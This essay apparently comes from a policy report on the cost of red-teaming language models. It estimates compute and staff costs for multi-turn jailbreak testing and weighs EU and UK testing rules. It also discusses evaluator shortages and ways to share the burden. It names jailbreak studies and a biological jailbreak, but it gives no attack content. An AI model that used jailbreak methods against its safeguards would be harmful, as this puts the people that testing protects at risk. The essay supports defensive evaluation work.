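A test with 500 goals, five attempts at each goal and ten turns per attempt involves 2,500 conversations and 25,000 replies from the target. If one model writes every attack message and another judges every reply, the testers need about 75,000 model calls.

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A model processes the whole conversation again each time it replies, so the cost grows faster than the conversation does. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens in the first turn and 10,000 in the tenth, for a total of 55,000 over the ten turns. At that rate, 2,500 conversations take 137.5 million tokens.

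Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. The table applies those prices to all three roles, assuming 200 tokens per attack message, 800 per reply and 100 per verdict.

| Role | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 117.5 million | 20 million | $1,740 |
| Attacker | 112.5 million | 5 million | $1,100 |
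| Judge | 137.5 million | 2.5 million | $1,200 |
| Total | 367.5 million | 27.5 million | $4,040 |

With one prompt per attempt instead of ten turns, the target would cost $84, about a twentieth as much, but the test would collect 2,500 replies instead of 25,000. Sending 25,000 separate prompts would cost $840, so for the same number of replies, the target costs only about twice as much with conversations as with separate prompts.

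Most of the rereading is also avoidable. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text its system has kept from an earlier call, which would cut the total to roughly $1,700, before any charge for storing the text. Using a cheaper model would also lower the cost. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Google charges $3 and $15 per million tokens for Gemini 4 Neon. At those prices, the target would cost about $650 even without reusing stored text.

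Other choices raise the cost. Many models reason before they answer, and developers usually charge for that text as output. If each of the 75,000 calls produced another 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost would rise from $4,040 to about $10,000. Gemini 4 Neon has four reasoning levels, and a thorough tester might want results for each. Testing all four levels in five languages, with and without filters, would mean 40 combinations and cost about $160,000, even without the extra reasoning. With 50 attempts per goal instead of five, the cost would be $1.6 million. Few testers would need every combination. They could run the full test on the usual configuration and a small sample on the others.

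Researchers have reported much lower costs for smaller experiments. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.067 per multi-turn attack, excluding the judge, with less than a third of that spent on the attacker. The cost was low partly because successful attacks took fewer than three turns on average. For *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), researchers spent about $600 on older commercial models, 60–70% of it on the judge, and about $150 more on developing the method.

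Judging was also the largest cost in *AutoRISE* (2026), a study of software that searches for new attacks. Its two runs cost $116 together, and 54–72% of that paid for three judges to score every reply. Using three judges in the budget above would raise the total to about $6,400 and the judges' share to 56%. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports a higher search cost than *AutoRISE*, at $500 to $1,000 for one five-day search, mostly for renting hardware.

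### What people cost

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, gives the most detailed estimate of staff time. It imagines a large social media service that has never done red teaming and wants to check whether its new chatbot would give children content promoting eating disorders. The service writes some prompts by hand, uses a language model to expand them to 10,000, and uses software to classify the results.

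Ofcom estimated that this would take 143 person-days, even with the automation. Only 55 of those days are for running the attacks. The other 88 are for assembling the team, defining the harm, developing scenarios, analysing the results and writing the report. Ofcom left out the extra cost of computing because it expected this to be immaterial for most services.

Ofcom did not put a price on the staff time, but it reports that OpenAI apparently paid the outside experts who tested GPT-4 about $100 an hour. At that rate, 143 eight-hour days would cost about $114,000, or 28 times the computing budget above. Staff time therefore makes up most of the cost of a single test. Computing can cost more than staff time when a developer repeats an automated test across dozens of settings, because much of the design work can be reused. New languages are an exception, because testers who know the language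 and culture have to adapt the attacks and check the results.

The other published figures are from 2022 to 2024, so they describe past practice:

- OpenAI had 50 experts spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4, which at $100 an hour comes to between $50,000 and $200,000.
- Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks.
- Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2, including about 20 of its own employees.
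- Google's exercises typically lasted between six weeks and three months.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find, can be cheaper because the company doesn't pay for failed searches. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used one to test its AI features. But a bounty records only successes, so it can't replace a test that measures how often attacks succeed.

Multi-turn testing adds a labour cost that Ofcom's example does not include. To check a judge, people have to read the conversations it scored. A ten-turn conversation of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, or half an hour's reading. Labelling 200 such conversations takes 100 hours, compared with about eight hours for 200 single replies. If three people label each conversation, as in the JailMeter study, the labelling costs $30,000 at $100 an hour, several times the cost of the automated test.

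One person could not do this work well without long breaks. An interviewee told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Some of the material is also distressing. Snap's testing platform blurred harmful images until a tester chose to see them, and Anthropic set up online spaces where its crowdworkers could support each other.

Dangerous replies need to be stored securely and seen by few people, and only a specialist can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests a PhD or three years of relevant work as evidence of suitable expertise. The law also limits testing for some material. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a tester who succeeds in generating it could face prosecution.

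Whether long test conversations justify this expense depends on the attacker. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users don't behave that way. Another complained that evaluators struggle to match bad actors, who may spend hours working on a model. Both points are reasonable. A shop could limit its tests to the length of its longest real chats, but a developer worried about weapons has to assume that attackers will be patient.

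### Twenty days and a new model every few weeks

The Code of Practice requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Its example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days. This is not a fixed minimum, so a developer could argue that a test it has used before needs less time.

Google announced its most recent model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks (杨, 2026, *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*). Google had already released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Its goal for these smaller models is "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence", according to 9to5Google (2026).

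Four 20-day tests run one after another take 80 business days, but seven weeks contain only 35. Google could still give each model its 20 days by testing several at once and starting well before release, but it would need more testers and would have to keep each model nearly unchanged during its test. If it retrains a model or replaces a filter on day 18, the results apply to a version that nobody will use.

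Faster computers would not shorten the 20 days much, because people spend most of that time on work such as adapting attacks to the new model and checking whether surprising results are real. At 20 seconds per call, a ten-turn conversation with an attacker and a judge takes ten minutes. With 50 conversations running at a time, all 2,500 finish in a little over eight hours.

### Which changes need a new test

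Under the code, changes to a model can require a new risk assessment, as can new attack methods. Such changes include further training, new tools, more computing power for reasoning and new uses. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model, though it may reuse parts of the old one that still apply. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they define.

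A developer may not know whether a change has weakened the safeguards until it tests them. An automated test that costs a few thousand dollars and runs overnight is a cheap way to find out. The table shows how a regulator could match the test to the change.

| Change | Reasonable test |
|---|---|
| New base model or major retraining | Full test, with human experts and outside evaluators |
| New refusal training, filters or standing instructions | Automated single-turn and multi-turn tests, with a full test if either rate clearly rises |
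| New tools or memory of earlier chats | Automated tests with new goals, plus experts who attack the new feature |
| New reasoning level | Automated tests at that level |
| New language | A smaller automated test, checked by people who know the language |
| New public attack method, same model | A test of that method on every model still in use |
| Change of price or screen layout | None |

Ofcom similarly recommends a new assessment after every major development, as well as before and after a company adds safety measures. Testing at both points shows what the measures achieved.

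The code also lets developers skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks than a model already assessed, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known differences, such as in its safeguards, that would foreseeably make it riskier. This could save a lot of effort on the smaller models that companies release most often.

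A low score for ability does not show how well a model resists attacks over a long conversation. In Cisco's tests, the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 resisted multi-turn attacks better than the full model, but nobody could have known that without testing them. Regulators could ask for one automated multi-turn test before a developer uses the exemption.

### Who bears the cost

The cost is small for the largest developers. The automated test and an exercise like Ofcom's together cost about $118,000, which is 0.02% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer under California's SB 53 and about 6% for a start-up with revenue of $2 million.

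In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the EU's code wrote that they had drafted its strictest duties for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or use other tools to keep the focus on the most advanced models. If the Commission does nothing, rules designed for the richest companies will apply to much smaller ones. The code does allow simpler compliance for small companies and lets them ask the AI Office for help.

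Companies that build on another firm's model may have to repeat their tests whenever that firm updates it, even if they have changed nothing themselves. At the prices in the budget above, the 400 conversations in the refund bot's test protocol would cost about $650, and two employees working on the test for a week might cost another $8,000. A chain of shops can afford that once, but perhaps not after every update.

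The model's developer could reduce this burden by publishing its own results, keeping old versions available for a fixed period and announcing changes in advance. The shop would then test only what is specific to its bot, such as the refund policy. Ofcom considers such testing particularly important when model developers don't share their full results. Without those results, many shops may each pay to find the same weakness.

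Open-weight projects often earn nothing from the people who use their models. A volunteer group might raise $1,000 for computing but could not easily find 143 days of skilled work. Charging the group for every product that others build also makes little sense. But if a model could help with mass-casualty weapons, a lack of money is a poor reason to skip the test, because the release cannot be undone.

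### Too few testers and officials

Regulators need people with the same skills. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". It was written in May, before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act.

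An official who works 220 days a year would need roughly eight months to complete one exercise of 143 days. Checking one model from each of 15 developers for a single risk would take about ten full-time staff. Checking monthly releases from all 15 for each of the four risks that the code specifies would take nearly 470. Even a well-staffed AI Office would therefore have to rely mostly on developers' own tests and check a selection.

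Higher budgets alone would not fill the posts. The chairs credit the UK AI Security Institute's success in hiring from leading developers to active headhunting, unusually high government pay for technical staff and fast recruitment. The British government has also hired outside help. In April 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that it had awarded a contract for such work in *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024). Finding someone who can do the work is harder than paying them. The seven hours of expert searching that the institute needed for its best-known biological jailbreak would cost only $700 at $100 an hour.

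A shortage of evaluators can also weaken the rule, because the code exempts developers that search early and find no evaluator, as long as they take the extra uncertainty into account. The search can be a public call open for 20 business days. A search of that length followed by a 20-day test would take eight weeks, longer than Google took to release four models. Developers that release often would need standing contracts with evaluators, which would leave fewer evaluators for everyone else.

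### Ways to share the burden

Exempting companies below a certain size is the simplest relief for small developers, but whether to do it should depend on the harm. Damage from refund fraud grows with the number of users, so exempting small companies adds little risk. For weapons, a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so a threshold based on what the model can do is better than one based on revenue.

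Tiered testing saves more. A developer with monthly releases would spend about $1.4 million a year on staff if it ran an exercise like Ofcom's on each one. Running the automated test every month and the full exercise twice a year would reduce that to about $277,000. The cheaper plan would miss some new kinds of attack for up to six months, so a major new model should trigger a full exercise even if none is scheduled.

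Shared services would avoid repeated spending on the same design work. *AutoRISE* reports that finding attacks cost $116 and estimates that testing each further model with them would cost $1 to $3. The code's recitals encourage developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and the UK institute already offers free testing software called Inspect. A public service could add secret goals, a maintained attacker and a judge that people have checked. The code forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs from outside tests without the evaluators' permission, which would help keep the goals secret. The main danger is that every developer would tune its models to the same test.

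Fees could fund such a service and the regulator's own staff. If developers paid the regulator and the regulator chose the testers, testers would have less reason to please the companies they assess. A fee per release would also make companies that release often pay for the extra work. At $120,000 per release, a company that kept up Google's autumn pace for a year would pay about $3.6 million, which is negligible for Google. The $120,000 fee would be a serious burden for the start-up with revenue of $2 million, so the regulator would have to reduce or waive it for small companies.

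Legal protection for outside testers would cost the public very little. Ofcom found that some developers prohibit independent red teaming, and that testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Ofcom cites criticism that these can favour those who share the company's values. A statute could extend the EU code's ban on retaliation to other developers, and protect researchers who test models without an invitation.

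Such a law would need conditions, because a criminal could also claim to be testing a model. It could require testers to register in advance, report serious flaws to the developer first and store dangerous replies securely. Developers could still block a suspicious account, but they would have to restore it once the tester showed that they had met those conditions.
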